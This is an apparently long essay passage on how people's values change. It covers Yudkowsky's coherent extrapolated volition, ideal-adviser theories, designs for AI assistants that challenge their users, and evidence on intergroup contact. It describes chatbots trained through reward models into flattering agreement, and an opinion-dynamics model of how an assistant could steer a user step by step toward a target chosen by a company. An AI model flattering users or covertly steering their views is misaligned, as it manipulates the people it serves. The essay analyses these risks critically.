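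Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account on a reference site about AI alignment, explains the problem with a thought experiment in which the ancient Greeks built such a system. They might have told it to maximize glorious deaths in battle. We may be making a similar mistake if we write our own best values into it. Having the system predict what people will think in a thousand years wouldn't be enough either, because by then they might have damaged their brains while trying to improve them. The Greeks would have needed a general description of which changes of mind count as progress, and Yudkowsky's proposal is an attempt to give one.

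He starts with everyone alive, and gives nobody extra votes for being wise or for having written the program. Arbital includes small children and isolated peoples who have never heard of AI, but leaves out animals and the dead. If people would want to protect animals after reflection, the result of the procedure should reflect that. Including the animals' own wishes from the start would lock in a decision that might be wrong, since some animals may want very strange things.

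The system then predicts how each person's wishes would change under several conditions, such as knowing more. For example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, so in one sense he wants box B. Another condition is thinking faster, which covers having more time and being more intelligent. After another week's thought, someone might see a much simpler way to get what they wanted.

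Yudkowsky also asks what people would want if they "were more the people we wished we were". Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and tells himself he is protecting others, but in fact he hates Steve. Fred believes hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes one day to stop hating anyone. A Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan, so the system shouldn't count the killing among the things Fred wants. In Maya's case, this condition might remove the part of her anger that she is ashamed of, but it would not remove a belief in repaying debts if she is proud of it.

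A further condition is that people "had grown up farther together", meaning that they had kept influencing one another. The procedure also takes into account which of their desires people would want it to count. It can rewrite or replace itself if they would prefer a different procedure after reflection, so Yudkowsky calls it an "initial dynamic".

Next, the system looks for agreement. It considers how strong and clear a preference is as well as how many people hold it, so a weak and confused preference held by 60% of people might lose to a strong and clear one held by 10%. Yudkowsky wanted the system to need more agreement to make something happen than to prevent something, especially when its predictions reach far beyond what people now understand. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't follow. The system shouldn't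 push cheesecake on anyone today, but it probably should stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes.

Where people still disagree after all this, the system should leave the matter open. In Arbital's example, nearly everyone might agree that they don't want a rogue machine to kill them but disagree about pizza toppings. The system would then protect them from the machine and let them order their own pizza. If it found no agreement about anything, Yudkowsky wanted it to stop safely and visibly.

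The rules for combining wishes can go badly wrong. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested a parliament in which delegates for different views bargain, so that a minority can spend its influence on what it cares about most. In the original version, if bargaining failed, each delegate had a chance of becoming dictator. Yudkowsky added a note to Arbital in 2023 accepting an objection from Thomas Cederborg. Suppose 1% of people sincerely want everyone else to live in hell, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If bargaining fails, the other 99% can expect

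0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01

which is slightly worse than nothing. They would therefore give up their whole future to the 1% in exchange for being spared hell. A different fallback rule would solve this particular problem, but the example shows how much can depend on a detail of the procedure that has nothing to do with anybody's reflection.

Most people might also still be selfish after extrapolation. As a check, Arbital suggests having the system separately extrapolate the wishes of the project's contributors and give them one yes-or-no vote on the result. If they say no, the system tries again, leaving out the parts of people that would disregard everyone else if they had the power. If the contributors reject that result too, it shuts down. This is a sensible precaution, but it gives the contributors a veto, which the original proposal was partly designed to avoid.

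None of this would change Maya's values. The system would only act on what she would think after reflection. Yudkowsky didn't want the system to argue with people or even show them its reasoning. He thought people should develop their own philosophies, because if they relied on asking their extrapolated selves, they might one day be told that asking was the only method they knew. So even the best-known proposal for extrapolating human values doesn't claim to make ordinary value change unnecessary.

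Yudkowsky was also much stricter about what people may do for their friends. He says nobody should extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond the point where the friend would readily agree. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his friends should defer to him. The assistants Maya uses are much closer to a fallible friend than to a verified superintelligence, so they should probably follow the rule for friends.

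### When the order of arguments matters

Full information may not be enough to determine what someone would end up valuing, because what they hear first can change how they respond to the rest. Suppose we rate how much Maya cares about family debts from 0 to 10, and she starts at 5. She then hears two stories. One, about a generous uncle, lowers the rating of anyone at 5 or below by 3 points but doesn't affect anyone above 5. The other, about a family ruined by unpaid loans, raises the rating of anyone at 5 or above by 3 points but doesn't affect anyone below 5. If Maya hears about the uncle first, she falls to 2 and the other story no longer affects her. If she hears about the ruined family first, she rises to 8 and stays there after hearing about the uncle.

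Many people's conclusions depend in this way on the order in which they encounter ideas and experiences, although real arguments don't have such neat thresholds. Someone who joins a political movement at twenty will read its critics differently from someone who read the critics first. More time to reflect might make both people more certain of their different conclusions.

One reply is to vary the order, as Sobel's ice-cream tester would. Yudkowsky's procedure likewise predicts a range of outcomes. He calls their variation "spread", and when it is large, the system should leave people's options open. If Maya ends up wanting to speak to her brother in 95 of 100 orders, she has learned something useful about herself. If she does in only 50, she can't work out which version to believe by reflecting more. Anyone who gives this reply avoids false confidence in extrapolation, but has to accept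 that reflection sometimes gives no answer.

Who chooses the order also matters, because the order can change the conclusion. An assistant that knew Maya well could show her every fact and argument, all accurate, in the order most likely to lead her to the conclusion it preferred. Shuffling the order would prevent this, and so would chance meetings, like the one with the stranger on the train, who spoke to her when he did because he happened to be sitting there. This is one reason to value encounters that nobody arranged, but a random-number generator would serve the same purpose.

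### Whether one person could understand every life

The philosopher Connie Rosati doubted that the idea of an ideal adviser makes sense. One of her arguments, which Norlin (1995) describes in a review of her work, is that you may not care what your adviser thinks. Suppose a woman has no empathy for her friends and freely points out their faults. Her adviser must feel the friends' discomfort to understand it, and may therefore want her to be kinder. But the woman doesn't share that feeling, so she has no more reason to obey than someone who hates chocolate has to order chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate-loving self would want them to.

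Rosati also argues that nobody could fully understand every kind of life. You need to be sensitive to appreciate a life of close attention to other people's feelings, but you probably need to be oblivious to appreciate a life of cheerful obliviousness. An adviser who could become either sort of person at will would have no settled personality from which to prefer one life to the other.

Norlin answers that Rosati hasn't shown such an adviser to be impossible. Rosati's arguments also apply only if the adviser must know everything. A theory could instead rely on what a person would want if she knew everything she was capable of knowing. That seems a good repair, and it keeps the adviser recognizably Maya. But what Maya is capable of knowing depends partly on how and with whom she grew up. So if developing that capacity requires independent people, the repaired theory assumes that they have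 already helped her develop it.

Rosati also thought that these theories deal poorly with the question of what kind of person to be, because they identify people with their current motives, which may conflict with their ideals. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu replies that people's ideals are among their motives. This is plausible in Maya's case, since her wish to be generous belongs to her as much as her anger does, even though it moves her less often.

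Sobel called idealization unworkable in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, fifteen years before he defended it. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* goes through his objections. A person's informed wishes would differ at different ages, and no single age's wishes seem to deserve priority. If some lives can be judged only by living them, the adviser would have to live each one, forget it before starting the next, and then remember them all at once. That might drive her mad. Even if it didn't, she might judge the lives quite differently when remembering them all than she did while living them. She might also decide, after living near-perfect lives, that the ordinary Maya would be better off dead.

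Muehlhauser and his co-author suggest replacing the single adviser with a parliament of simulated Mayas, from different starting ages or paths of development, who vote and trade with one another. This deals with the disagreement between ages and removes the need for amnesia. But it doesn't clearly prevent the parliament from looking down on Maya's actual life, and a parliament picked at random might contain many Mayas whose lives had driven them mad. As the post points out, an imperfect parliament can still be useful if it only has to help an AI learn what Maya values. A philosophical definition of her good has to meet a higher standard.

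In a comment on the post, Yudkowsky questioned whether living a life is always the best way to judge it. If he were addicted to heroin, he would think heroin was a wonderful idea, but he doesn't want an adviser to count that as a reason to give him any. This seems right, and it makes the view that reflection is enough harder to defend. Even someone who knew everything about an experience couldn't tell from that whether it would inform them or merely change what they want.

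All of the parliament's members are Maya, and that weakness matters more here than its chance of going mad. They have lived different lives, but each of them started from her upbringing and her picture of other people. They would probably catch many of her mistakes, but they would be much less likely to catch one that every version of her makes.

### Choices that nobody can extrapolate

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith was drawn to the idea that what we should value depends on what an idealized version of us would value, but came to think that it leaves some of the most important choices open. We first have to choose how to idealize a person, and more facts won't settle whether to trust Maya when she is calm or when she is passionate, or how far to let a simple principle override a strong intuition. We could use the method she already prefers, but she may be undecided or wrong. We could instead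 ask which method an idealized Maya would prefer, but we would already need a method to idealize her.

It isn't enough that the method approves of itself. Carlsmith points out that brainwashing could pass that test too, as Elsa's cult would.

Carlsmith also imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with intricate machines for reasons the ordinary Carlsmith can't understand. The ordinary Carlsmith would rather have a field of happy puppies. It's unclear whether the larger mind has seen something precious or has become a different creature. Carlsmith concludes that it's best to treat idealized selves as advisers. We can decide how far to trust them, and even if they all agreed, we would still have to decide whether to follow them.

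Yudkowsky's answer to the circle is to start with people as they are. We can ask what Maya would count as wisdom if she knew a little more, let that slightly wiser Maya revise the answer, and track how far she has moved. She doesn't have to be wise before she starts. But someone still has to choose the first step, as Yudkowsky acknowledges: "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision."

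Carlsmith's argument counts against letting a system make these choices for Maya without telling her. The choice of method partly determines what she will come to value, so she isn't really steering the change if someone else has chosen the method. But the argument doesn't show that she needs company, because a hermit could make these choices too.

### Who grows up with whom

The condition that people "had grown up farther together" brings other people into the procedure. Yudkowsky says the system should not predict the person you would become if you made all your decisions alone in a padded cell. He argues that people influence one another, so a prediction that ignored this would be inaccurate, and that some of that influence makes them nicer. He also allows the system to leave out social influences that don't seem worth extrapolating, such as a search for the most appealing trash-talk TV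 show.

He doesn't say who meets whom, or on what terms. Maya could grow up farther together with her brother, or with a thousand people who already think that relatives should repay their debts. Copying the contacts people have now would also copy their habit of avoiding each other, while mixing everybody at random would mean predicting a society that has never existed. The terms of contact would matter too, as Newton's years among his captives showed.

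Leaving out bad influences carries a risk too. Anderson credits contention with changing minds about slavery. Newton, when he was a slave captain, would have seen that contention as a bad influence, and a filter built on his judgment would have removed it. Yudkowsky can reply that the filter should reflect everybody's extrapolated judgment, including the captives'. That is a good reply, but it works only if the procedure includes the captives from the start.

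Arbital's later account doesn't include the phrase. It describes people who know everything the AI knows, can consider all the arguments, and have better self-knowledge and self-control. Other people can still affect Maya's extrapolated values under these conditions, through facts about them and arguments they would make. But none of these conditions requires her to deal with anyone, so much depends on how well the system can model people she hasn't listened to.

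### The trouble with simulated brothers

Suppose a system predicts how Maya's values would change if she spent a year talking to her brother. It will need a model of him. If the model is faithful, the simulated brother will have his own aims and memories, lose patience with her, and bring up things she would rather forget. She would then be dealing with an independent agent in every way that matters to the prediction. The system would still rely on contact with other people, though in simulated form, so its prediction is hardly evidence that reflection can do without such contact.

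Simulating people faithfully may also harm them. Yudkowsky thinks that perfect prediction of a person is impossible, partly because of quantum randomness, and that a detailed enough simulation might itself be a person. If the simulated brother is a person, Maya could hurt him by calling him a swindler. Checking for order dependence would make this worse, since the system might run the conversation hundreds of times and delete him after each one. A reader's comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* quotes Iain M. Banks's novel *The Hydrogen Sonata*, in which most advanced civilizations either avoid creating simulated people or never switch them off.

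The system could use less detailed models that aren't conscious. Yudkowsky accepts that this might limit how accurately it could predict individuals, and he worries that it could bias the results or prevent extrapolation from starting. He hopes that large groups would be easier to predict. For example, the system might calculate a 99% probability that between 78% and 82% of humanity would agree with some proposal after reflection, even though it couldn't predict whether you would walk into a particular barbershop five years from now. That might be accurate enough for emergency measures that nearly everyone would want, but it is much less useful to Maya, who needs a prediction about one person, her brother.

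The easiest method is to infer what the brother would say from what Maya says about him, but this imagined brother will have the same gaps in his knowledge as the cousin she imagined. If she has never heard about the rent, he won't mention it, and more time and intelligence won't help much. She may come away more confident because she has heard both sides of the argument, even though both came from her.

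Between these extremes, a system could learn about the brother from sources other than Maya, such as his messages, his bank records or an interview with him. It might then know about the rent without simulating a conscious person.

This is probably the best method available, and it weakens the dilemma, since a model can be informative without being a person. But it works only because the brother has lived his own life and left some record of it. The record may also lack what Maya most needs to know. He may never have told anyone why he called the loan a gift, and he may not know himself until she asks.

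### Extrapolating Maya alone or with her brother

If a system extrapolates only Maya's values, her brother counts only as much as she would care about him after reflection. If that turns out to be very little, he would lose his sister and his objection would not count, however accurately the system modeled it.

Yudkowsky rejected individual extrapolation as a starting point, mainly because a collective procedure could later let everyone go their own way, whereas separate individual procedures could never change the rules for how people affect each other. He also pointed out that a six-month-old doesn't have the aim of becoming an ordinary human adult. That aim comes from the child's genes and parents, so extrapolating from the infant alone might produce something very strange. Maya has far more to reflect with than an infant, but she too may lack something that only other people would have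 given her.

A system could instead extrapolate Maya's and her brother's values separately and then compare the results. His wishes would count in their own right, but neither of them would have influenced the other. If the system extrapolated their values together, she might learn about the rent and he might learn what the loan had cost her. They could then agree on something neither would have reached alone.

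Including everyone has one clear advantage over real contact. Newton could silence his captives, but a procedure that gave everyone's extrapolated wishes equal standing would still count theirs. But powerless people often leave the fewest records, so the system might model them worst. They could also lose to a selfish majority, which Yudkowsky calls a real possibility.

A personal assistant that models its user's values comes much closer to extrapolating Maya alone. The collective version might do little about her quarrel with her brother. People would probably still disagree about family loans after a great deal of reflection, so the system would leave the two of them to settle it.

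## The case for challenge fitted to the person

Someone might grant that Maya can't find all her blind spots by reflecting and still think she doesn't need the stranger on the train. On this middle view, the agreeable assistant harms her by agreeing, and it wastes knowledge of her that it could use to challenge her.

Maya may dismiss the stranger's remark about siblings and debts because he knows nothing about her. An assistant that has helped her for years might have a record of her telling a cousin to forget about some money, and could ask her what was different about that case. She would find this harder to dismiss, since the objection is based on her own past conduct. Good teachers also fit challenges to the person. A piano teacher, for example, picks a piece slightly too hard for a particular pupil and words criticism so that the pupil comes back next week, without pretending that wrong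 notes were right.

The position requires the assistant to tailor only how it delivers a challenge. Its judgment of the quarrel has to stay the same whoever asks, or it is no better than the challenging assistant Maya has already tried.

The philosopher John Dewey's account of reflection gives some support to the idea that the harm comes from agreement. Dewey thought that people reflect when they are in doubt, and put off judging until they have looked into the matter. Tankelevitch, Kittur and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding, Protecting, and Augmenting Human Cognition with Generative AI*, report the argument that polished, agreeable AI answers may remove this doubt before people start to inquire. If that is right, a well-placed question from a machine could restore the doubt. But researchers are still working out which features of AI answers affect critical thinking.

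### Feedback that depends on what the user does

Compton and Nagendran (2026), in *AI Should Not Only Be Helpful. It Should Be Contingent*, argue that an assistant of this kind would need to give contingent feedback, which depends on what the user does. They don't object to warmth, only to approval that never varies. If Maya drafts a cruel message and then a fair one, and the assistant praises both, the praise can't teach her which is better. Compton and Nagendran draw on the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who held that people learn from the consequences of their behavior, such as whether a joke gets a laugh or an apology restores trust. Contingent feedback therefore includes specific praise when something works.

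They blame the sameness on the usual training method. Developers show people pairs of chatbot answers and ask which they prefer. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict these choices, and developers then train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. The raters have no particular incentive to consider how the person receiving the advice would take it. They will probably prefer an answer telling Maya that her message is strong and honest to one telling her that her brother will stop reading at the second line. The reward model then gives agreeable answers high scores even when they aren't better, and the chatbot learns to avoid friction.

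Compton and Nagendran would add a separate "social consequence model". The chatbot would draft several replies, and this model would predict the likely effect of each, such as defensiveness, openness or the repair of a quarrel. Because ratings of single answers couldn't train it, it would need transcripts of two people talking, with a record of how each affected the other, or simulated conversations in which one party's state changes with what the other says.

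Suppose Maya asks for help telling her brother that he is a thief. One draft reply polishes her sentence. Another points out that "thief" will probably make him defend himself, when she has said she wants to know why he called the loan a gift. The second reply should score higher if she wants an explanation, though the first might if she wants to hurt him. Replies can be scored only against a goal, and Compton and Nagendran would have the system choose its reply based on the "inferred goals of the conversation".

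They would also score whole conversations, treating each one as a partially observable Markov process. The user is always in some state that the system can't observe directly, and the next state depends on the current one and on what the system says. The hidden state would include trust, resistance, clarity and emotional closeness. A scorer would infer from Maya's words how these changed from turn to turn, and estimate whether a different reply would have led to a better outcome. A blunt question might raise her resistance at first but leave her much clearer about what she wants ten minutes later. Someone rating that question on its own would mark it down, but a score for the whole conversation could give it credit.

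This is a proposal, and no working system exists yet. Compton and Nagendran admit that their variables are imperfect proxies. They also warn that the system might become too critical, misread the manners of other cultures, or teach people to please the software rather than deal with each other. The hidden states also describe only the user, so they could show Maya's trust in the assistant rising without showing that her brother's trust in her was falling. And the score might look the same whether her resistance dropped because she had understood something or because she was worn down.

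### What other designs do with the user's values

Three earlier proposals would also use a machine to improve people's moral thinking, and they differ mainly in how they treat the user's existing values.

*The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) proposes software that treats its user's values as instructions. The adviser is modelled on the philosopher Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", who knows every non-moral fact and is impartial, calm and consistent. Users would state their principles, pick a ready-made version such as one set up by Catholic experts, or answer questions from which the software would infer their principles. The advice would then take the form "if these are your principles, you ought to do this". Experts would also set basic filters so that the software never advised anyone to kill or steal.

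An adviser that follows Maya's principles can still challenge her. If she tells it that relatives should settle debts exactly as strangers do, it might tell her to repay her parents for the deposit on her flat. She would then have to repay them or admit that she doesn't quite believe the principle. Giubilini and Savulescu welcome such conflicts because the conflicts push people to adjust their principles and their particular judgments until the two fit together. In their example, a utilitarian whose adviser says to give away most of their income might settle on giving a third, or might drop utilitarianism as too demanding.

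Lara and Deckers (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, think this leaves the user too passive. She supplies her values, the machine reasons from them, and she accepts or rejects the result. If the machine broke down, she might decide no better than she did before using it. They also doubt that people would question values that a reliable machine keeps basing its advice on. This is slightly unfair to Giubilini and Savulescu, who do expect people to revise their principles, but only when the advice surprises them. If the adviser told Maya that her principle supported cutting her brother off, she would have no reason to reconsider it.

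Their Socratic assistant would start with no list of values and treat the user's values as claims to examine. Maya would answer first and make the final decision. In between, the assistant would ask what evidence she had that her brother understood the money as a loan, what she meant by "family", and whether two of her reasons contradicted each other. It would tell her how her view compared with common opinion and the main positions in ethics. It might also point out that she had slept badly and not eaten, and so was in a poor state to make an important decision. In a later paper, *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, Lara (2021) argues that AI would improve on human instruction only if it strengthened people's capacity to decide for themselves. Others have since taken up both ideas. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* describes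 the case for advisers that help people reflect and don't act as moral authorities, and *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor* presents an adviser built from several language models.

Cai, Arawjo and Glassman (2024), in *Antagonistic AI*, go further and ask whether rude, dismissive or confrontational systems might sometimes do people good. One type they describe opposes the user's values, beliefs or ideas, so it uses information about them mainly to attack them. The authors tried such systems on themselves. When one author typed in a personal difficulty, the system replied, roughly, that they had better things to do, and the author put the phone down and got on with something else. Ordinary GPT-4 had offered sympathy and a list of suggestions, which kept the author typing without relieving the distress. Another antagonistic system told an author that quitting smoking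 was "a stupid idea".

Cai and colleagues also held a two-hour workshop in which 17 people invented antagonistic products, but they acknowledge that they have no controlled evidence that any of this helps. Their best example may be their own paper. They asked GPT-4 to criticize a draft as harshly as it could, and the main criticisms were that they had neglected ethics and evidence. They felt defensive, then revised the paper. It probably mattered that they had asked for the criticism and could judge for themselves whether it was fair. Milder designs have had some early tests, and Tankelevitch and colleagues mention agents that ask designers reflective questions while they work.

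### How softening a view can help someone hear it

People often dismiss a view that is too far from their own. Researchers who simulate how opinions spread call this "bounded confidence". In the version that *Optimal Opinion Control* (Hegselmann, König and colleagues, 2014) credits to Krause, who defined it in 1997, people average their opinion with all the opinions within a fixed distance and ignore the rest. *Modeling Social Dynamics in a Collaborative Environment* (Iñiguez, 2014) uses a version for pairs, in which two people whose opinions differ by more than a threshold don't affect each other, and otherwise each moves a fixed share of the way toward the other.

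Suppose, with invented numbers, that the rule for pairs applies to Maya alone and the assistant never changes its view. Her view, that the loan is reason enough to cut her brother off, starts at 0, and the opposite view, that the loan has no bearing on whether they speak, is at 1. She ignores any view more than 0.3 away from hers and moves 20% of the way toward any other view she hears.

If the stranger states the opposite view plainly, she doesn't move, however often he repeats it. If the assistant softens it by 75%, she hears it at 0.25, which is close enough that she moves 20% of 0.25, or 0.05. The effect of the first conversation depends on the softening as follows.

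| Softening | Where Maya hears the view | How far she moves |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0 (ignored) |
| 60% | 0.40 | 0 (ignored) |
| 70% | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 0 (nothing to move toward) |

With the same 75% softening each time, every talk closes 5% of the remaining gap, so the gap after n talks is 0.95<sup>n</sup>. After 24 talks it is about 0.29. By then Maya can hear the opposite view stated plainly, and the stranger could take over. An assistant that always placed its view exactly 0.3 away from hers would bring her to that point in 12 talks.

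On these assumptions, the blunt stranger and the perfect flatterer both leave Maya's view unchanged, while a partly tailored assistant shifts it. Some moral educators work on a similar principle when they give children arguments just beyond their present level. But the result depends heavily on the assumptions. Some people are jolted by a blunt remark that they would ignore in the model. If Maya slipped back by 0.05 between talks, she would never make progress. Some things that change minds also don't lie on a line between two opinions. The friend's news about the rent, for example, isn't a milder version of the stranger's view, and Maya might accept it at once.

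It may also be hard to keep softening at 75%. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025) recruited 266 people to consider topics such as whether schools should encourage parents to track their children by GPS. Some read a fixed statement opposing their view, and the rest debated GPT-4o, which had instructions to argue against them. GPT-4o moved an average of 1.19 points toward or past neutral on a five-point scale, and 1.48 points when it had personal details about the user. The people who debated it did not change their own opinions significantly more than those who only read a statement. They noticed the chatbot moving toward their views but underestimated how far it had moved.

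This is worse than softening. In the illustration, the assistant keeps its view at 1 and chooses how much of it to show, but in the experiment the opposing view itself moved toward the user's, until much less disagreement remained. Personal stories were among the things most likely to shift the chatbot, and people describing a family quarrel mostly tell personal stories. The drift is not inevitable, though. *To Manipulate or Not* (2026) had language models debate each other and found that some gave way much more readily than others. A developer could test for this before offering anyone a challenging assistant.

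### Who sets the target

The arithmetic is the same whether or not the view at 1 is true or good for Maya. If a company, or anyone else who controlled the assistant, put contempt for people who owe money at 1, the same 24 talks would bring her within reach of that view. The main objection to fitted challenge is that the procedure that makes it work could also lead her, a little at a time, to almost any view.

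Hegselmann and colleagues studied this kind of steering mathematically, using a campaigner who can state any opinion, sincere or not, and whom the listeners take to be sincere. In their main example, eleven voters start with opinions spaced evenly from 0 to 1, and each voter ignores opinions more than 0.15 from its own. The campaigner wants as many voters as possible between 0.375 and 0.625. Three start there, and ten well-chosen statements can bring in all eleven. They also proved that one campaigner can always bring every listener into a chosen range in a limited number of steps, if neither the listeners nor the range are too near the ends of the scale. Working out the best campaign is hard with eleven voters who also influence one another, but an assistant talking to Maya has one listener and perhaps years of conversations to learn what she will tolerate.

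They point out that a vaccination campaign could use the same method, and suggest a rule that speakers may state only opinions close to their own. In Maya's case this rule would block both the manipulator and the helpful assistant. An assistant whose view is at 1 has to say something at 0.3 or below to be heard at all, which is at least 0.7 from its own view. A better rule would require honesty. The friend can honestly tell Maya that her brother may really have thought the money was a gift, even though this is only a small part of what the friend believes. She would be deceiving Maya if she pretended it was all she thought, but the two cases look identical in the model.

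The friend has a target too, since she would like the two of them to speak. But Maya knows what the friend wants and can argue her out of it, and other people in Maya's life want other things. A company that set one target for millions of users would move them all in the same direction.

Most of the proposals say too little about who chooses the goal. Contingent AI would infer it from the conversation, so it would train Maya in different habits depending on whether it took her to want peace or a clean break. Cai and colleagues recognize the difficulty and don't claim to have solved it. They ask when one product from their workshop, which would interrupt people about to overspend on food delivery, would begin to spoil the enjoyment of life. Giubilini and Savulescu let users choose their own principles, but hope the adviser might ideally become "perhaps even persuader" and draw people toward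 more objective moral codes, which someone would have to choose.

Even the Socratic assistant, which isn't designed to lead users to a particular conclusion, has a fairly modest value built in, which is consistency. It would press Maya to find one ultimate standard that made all her judgments coherent, but she may think that no single standard covers both love and fairness. Lara and Deckers argue elsewhere in the paper that valuing consistency is a moral judgment and not a rule of logic. They also expect the assistant to influence people more than human advisers do, partly because software could win trust by matching the user's personality, so even a modest built-in value is worth telling users about.

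Gradual persuasion can be acceptable when the person knows the target. Daniel's friend could have started him on the most tuneful jazz records and worked up to the difficult ones, and he would have thanked her, because he knew the goal and shared it. Maya could ask an assistant to build up slowly to the best case for her brother. Knowing the plan, she might see the view at 0.25 as a step towards the one at 1 and dismiss both. But a method that works only while she doesn't know about it is unlikely to produce a change that she still endorses once she does. Developers could test whether a method depends on users not knowing the target by telling some of them and checking whether the effect persists.

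Maya must also be able to stop. Cai and colleagues recommend an emergency stop that is always available, control over how harsh the system is, and limits that keep it to what the user agreed to. These safeguards should work reasonably well for insults, which people notice, but they work less well for steps of 0.05. No single conversation would give Maya much reason to stop, and after 14 she would be more than halfway to the other view, so she would already half agree with it when deciding whether to continue. The assistant could keep her original account of the quarrel and show it to her every few weeks, so that she could see how far her view had moved since the start.

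Being able to stop the challenges also has a drawback, because Maya can do it just when an objection starts to affect her. A friend can drop the subject and raise it again later. If an assistant did that after she had told it to stop, it would take away the control that made its challenges acceptable.

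## Does meeting people from other groups change what people value?

Psychologists and economists have spent decades testing whether dealings between members of different social groups, known as intergroup contact, reduce prejudice. Their experiments are useful evidence on how independent people change each other's values, although nobody designed them for that purpose. A roommate of another race or a teammate of another religion is usually an independent agent, and prejudice is partly a matter of values because it affects whose interests a person takes seriously.

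### The contact hypothesis

The American psychologist Gordon Allport proposed the contact hypothesis in *The Nature of Prejudice* (1954), as the United States was beginning to desegregate. He didn't think putting people side by side would be enough. *Has Intergroup Contact Delivered?* (Lowe, 2025) lists the usual four conditions. The groups should have equal status in the situation, share a goal, cooperate to reach it, and have the support of authorities, law or custom. A mixed soccer team in an official league meets all four, while a family and its cleaner meet few, even if they see each other every week for years.

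Allport's student Thomas Pettigrew later suggested how contact might work. People learn that some of their beliefs about the other group are false. They start treating its members differently, then change their attitudes to match their behavior because the mismatch is uncomfortable. They also make friends in the other group and reconsider the norms of their own.

Not all of this would be healthy value change. Correcting a false belief changes someone's view of the facts, though their values may change as a result. Bringing attitudes into line with behavior can change values without giving the person a reason to change them, and it would work just as well in Elsa's cult. Reassessing one's own group's norms comes closest to what Anderson hopes for when an outsider challenges an outlook.

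### Why the estimates fell

Pettigrew and Linda Tropp seemed to have settled the matter when they pooled 515 studies in *A meta-analytic test of intergroup contact theory* (2006). The studies covered more than 250,000 people in 38 countries, and the average correlation between contact and prejudice was about −0.21. Ignoring the minus sign, a standard formula turns a correlation r into a difference d between people with and without contact, in standard deviations (SD):

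d = 2r / √(1 − r²) = 0.42 / 0.98 ≈ 0.43

But about 95% of these studies did not assign contact at random. People who are less prejudiced to begin with are more likely to make friends from other groups, so a survey can show a strong correlation even if contact has not changed anyone's attitudes.

Lowe describes a stricter 2019 review in which Elizabeth Levy Paluck and two colleagues included only experiments that assigned contact at random and measured its effects after a delay. The 27 they found had an average effect of 0.39 SD, almost as large as the earlier estimate. However, effects were larger in the less precise experiments, and the three whose researchers had filed a detailed analysis plan in advance averaged only 0.016 SD.

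That pattern suggests publication bias, which arises when researchers are more likely to write up striking results and journals are more likely to publish them. Suppose contact really reduces prejudice by 0.08 SD, and many teams each test it on 100 people, half of whom get contact. With samples this small, a result must reach about 0.39 SD to be statistically significant. If only significant results in the expected direction appear in print, every published study will overstate the effect by a factor of almost five or more, even if every team is honest. Researchers can also analyze their data in several ways and report whichever version reaches significance, which is called p-hacking.

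Pre-registration (publicly posting a study's plan before running it) makes both problems easier to avoid. Lowe searched three public registries, found 53 suitable experiments and obtained results for 41 of them, with 39,623 participants. He counted only the outcomes that researchers had named in advance as their main ones. The average effect of contact alone was 0.08 SD, enough to raise the share of people giving the tolerant answer to a yes-or-no question from 50% to 54%. When contact was combined with something else, such as job training, the effect was 0.13 SD.

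The latest review, *Reducing Prejudice* (Clochard, 2026), is more favorable. It covers 209 outcomes from 61 papers on face-to-face contact, whether or not the researchers had registered their plans, and found an average effect of 0.29 SD. In a trust game, that equals entrusting a stranger with about one more token out of ten. Clochard also found signs of publication bias and p-hacking. Correcting for publication bias lowered the estimate to 0.24, and a deliberately cautious correction for p-hacking lowered it to 0.17. In registered studies alone, the estimate was 0.15.

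The last column of the table gives the chance that a randomly chosen person who had contact is less prejudiced than a randomly chosen person who didn't, assuming scores follow a bell curve. If contact had no effect, the chance would be 50%.

| Review | Studies | Average effect (SD) | Chance of being less prejudiced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pettigrew and Tropp | 515, few of them randomized | 0.43 | 62% |
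| Paluck and colleagues | 27 randomized | 0.39 | 61% |
| Clochard, all papers | 61 randomized | 0.29 | 58% |
| Clochard, registered only | Part of the 61 | 0.15 | 54% |
| Lowe, contact plus other activities | Pre-registered | 0.13 | 54% |
| Lowe, contact alone | Pre-registered | 0.08 | 52% |

Lowe and Clochard disagree less than their headline figures suggest. Clochard's average includes programs that combine contact with other activities, and Clochard's 0.15 for registered studies is close to Lowe's 0.13 for these combined programs. Some of the remaining difference comes from choices about which results to record. When Lowe applied his own rules to 13 studies that also appear in an earlier version of Clochard's review, he got 0.04 SD where Clochard had 0.12. Lowe's figures seem safer for predicting what the next program will achieve, because they use outcomes that researchers committed to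 before seeing the data.

A small average change could still include important changes in a few people. A move from 50% to 54% might mean that four people in a hundred had a real change of heart and the rest had none, or that everyone softened slightly. The average would be the same in both cases, though they would be quite different changes of value.

### Soccer, cricket and shared rooms

In *Building social cohesion between Christians and Muslims through soccer in post-ISIS Iraq*, Mousa worked with amateur teams of Christians whom the Islamic State had driven from their homes. Many of them believed their Muslim neighbors had been complicit. Each team received three extra players for a two-month league, and a random draw decided whether they were Muslims or fellow Christians.

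Six months after the league ended, Christians from the mixed teams were 49 percentage points more likely than the others to be training with Muslims. They were also 26 points more likely to vote for a Muslim on another team to win a sportsmanship prize, and 13 points more likely to say they would join a mixed team next season. Mousa detected no difference off the field, either in attendance at a mixed dinner or in use of an $8 voucher at a restaurant in Muslim-majority Mosul, 40 minutes away by car. The voucher was a demanding test, since going to Mosul took time and fuel and probably frightened some players.

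They agreed more strongly that dividing Iraq into ethnic and religious groups is arbitrary, but they were no more comfortable with the idea of Muslim neighbors and no less inclined to blame Muslims for what Christians had suffered. Their view of these divisions was the closest thing in the experiment to a new principle, and apparently they didn't apply it to potential neighbors.

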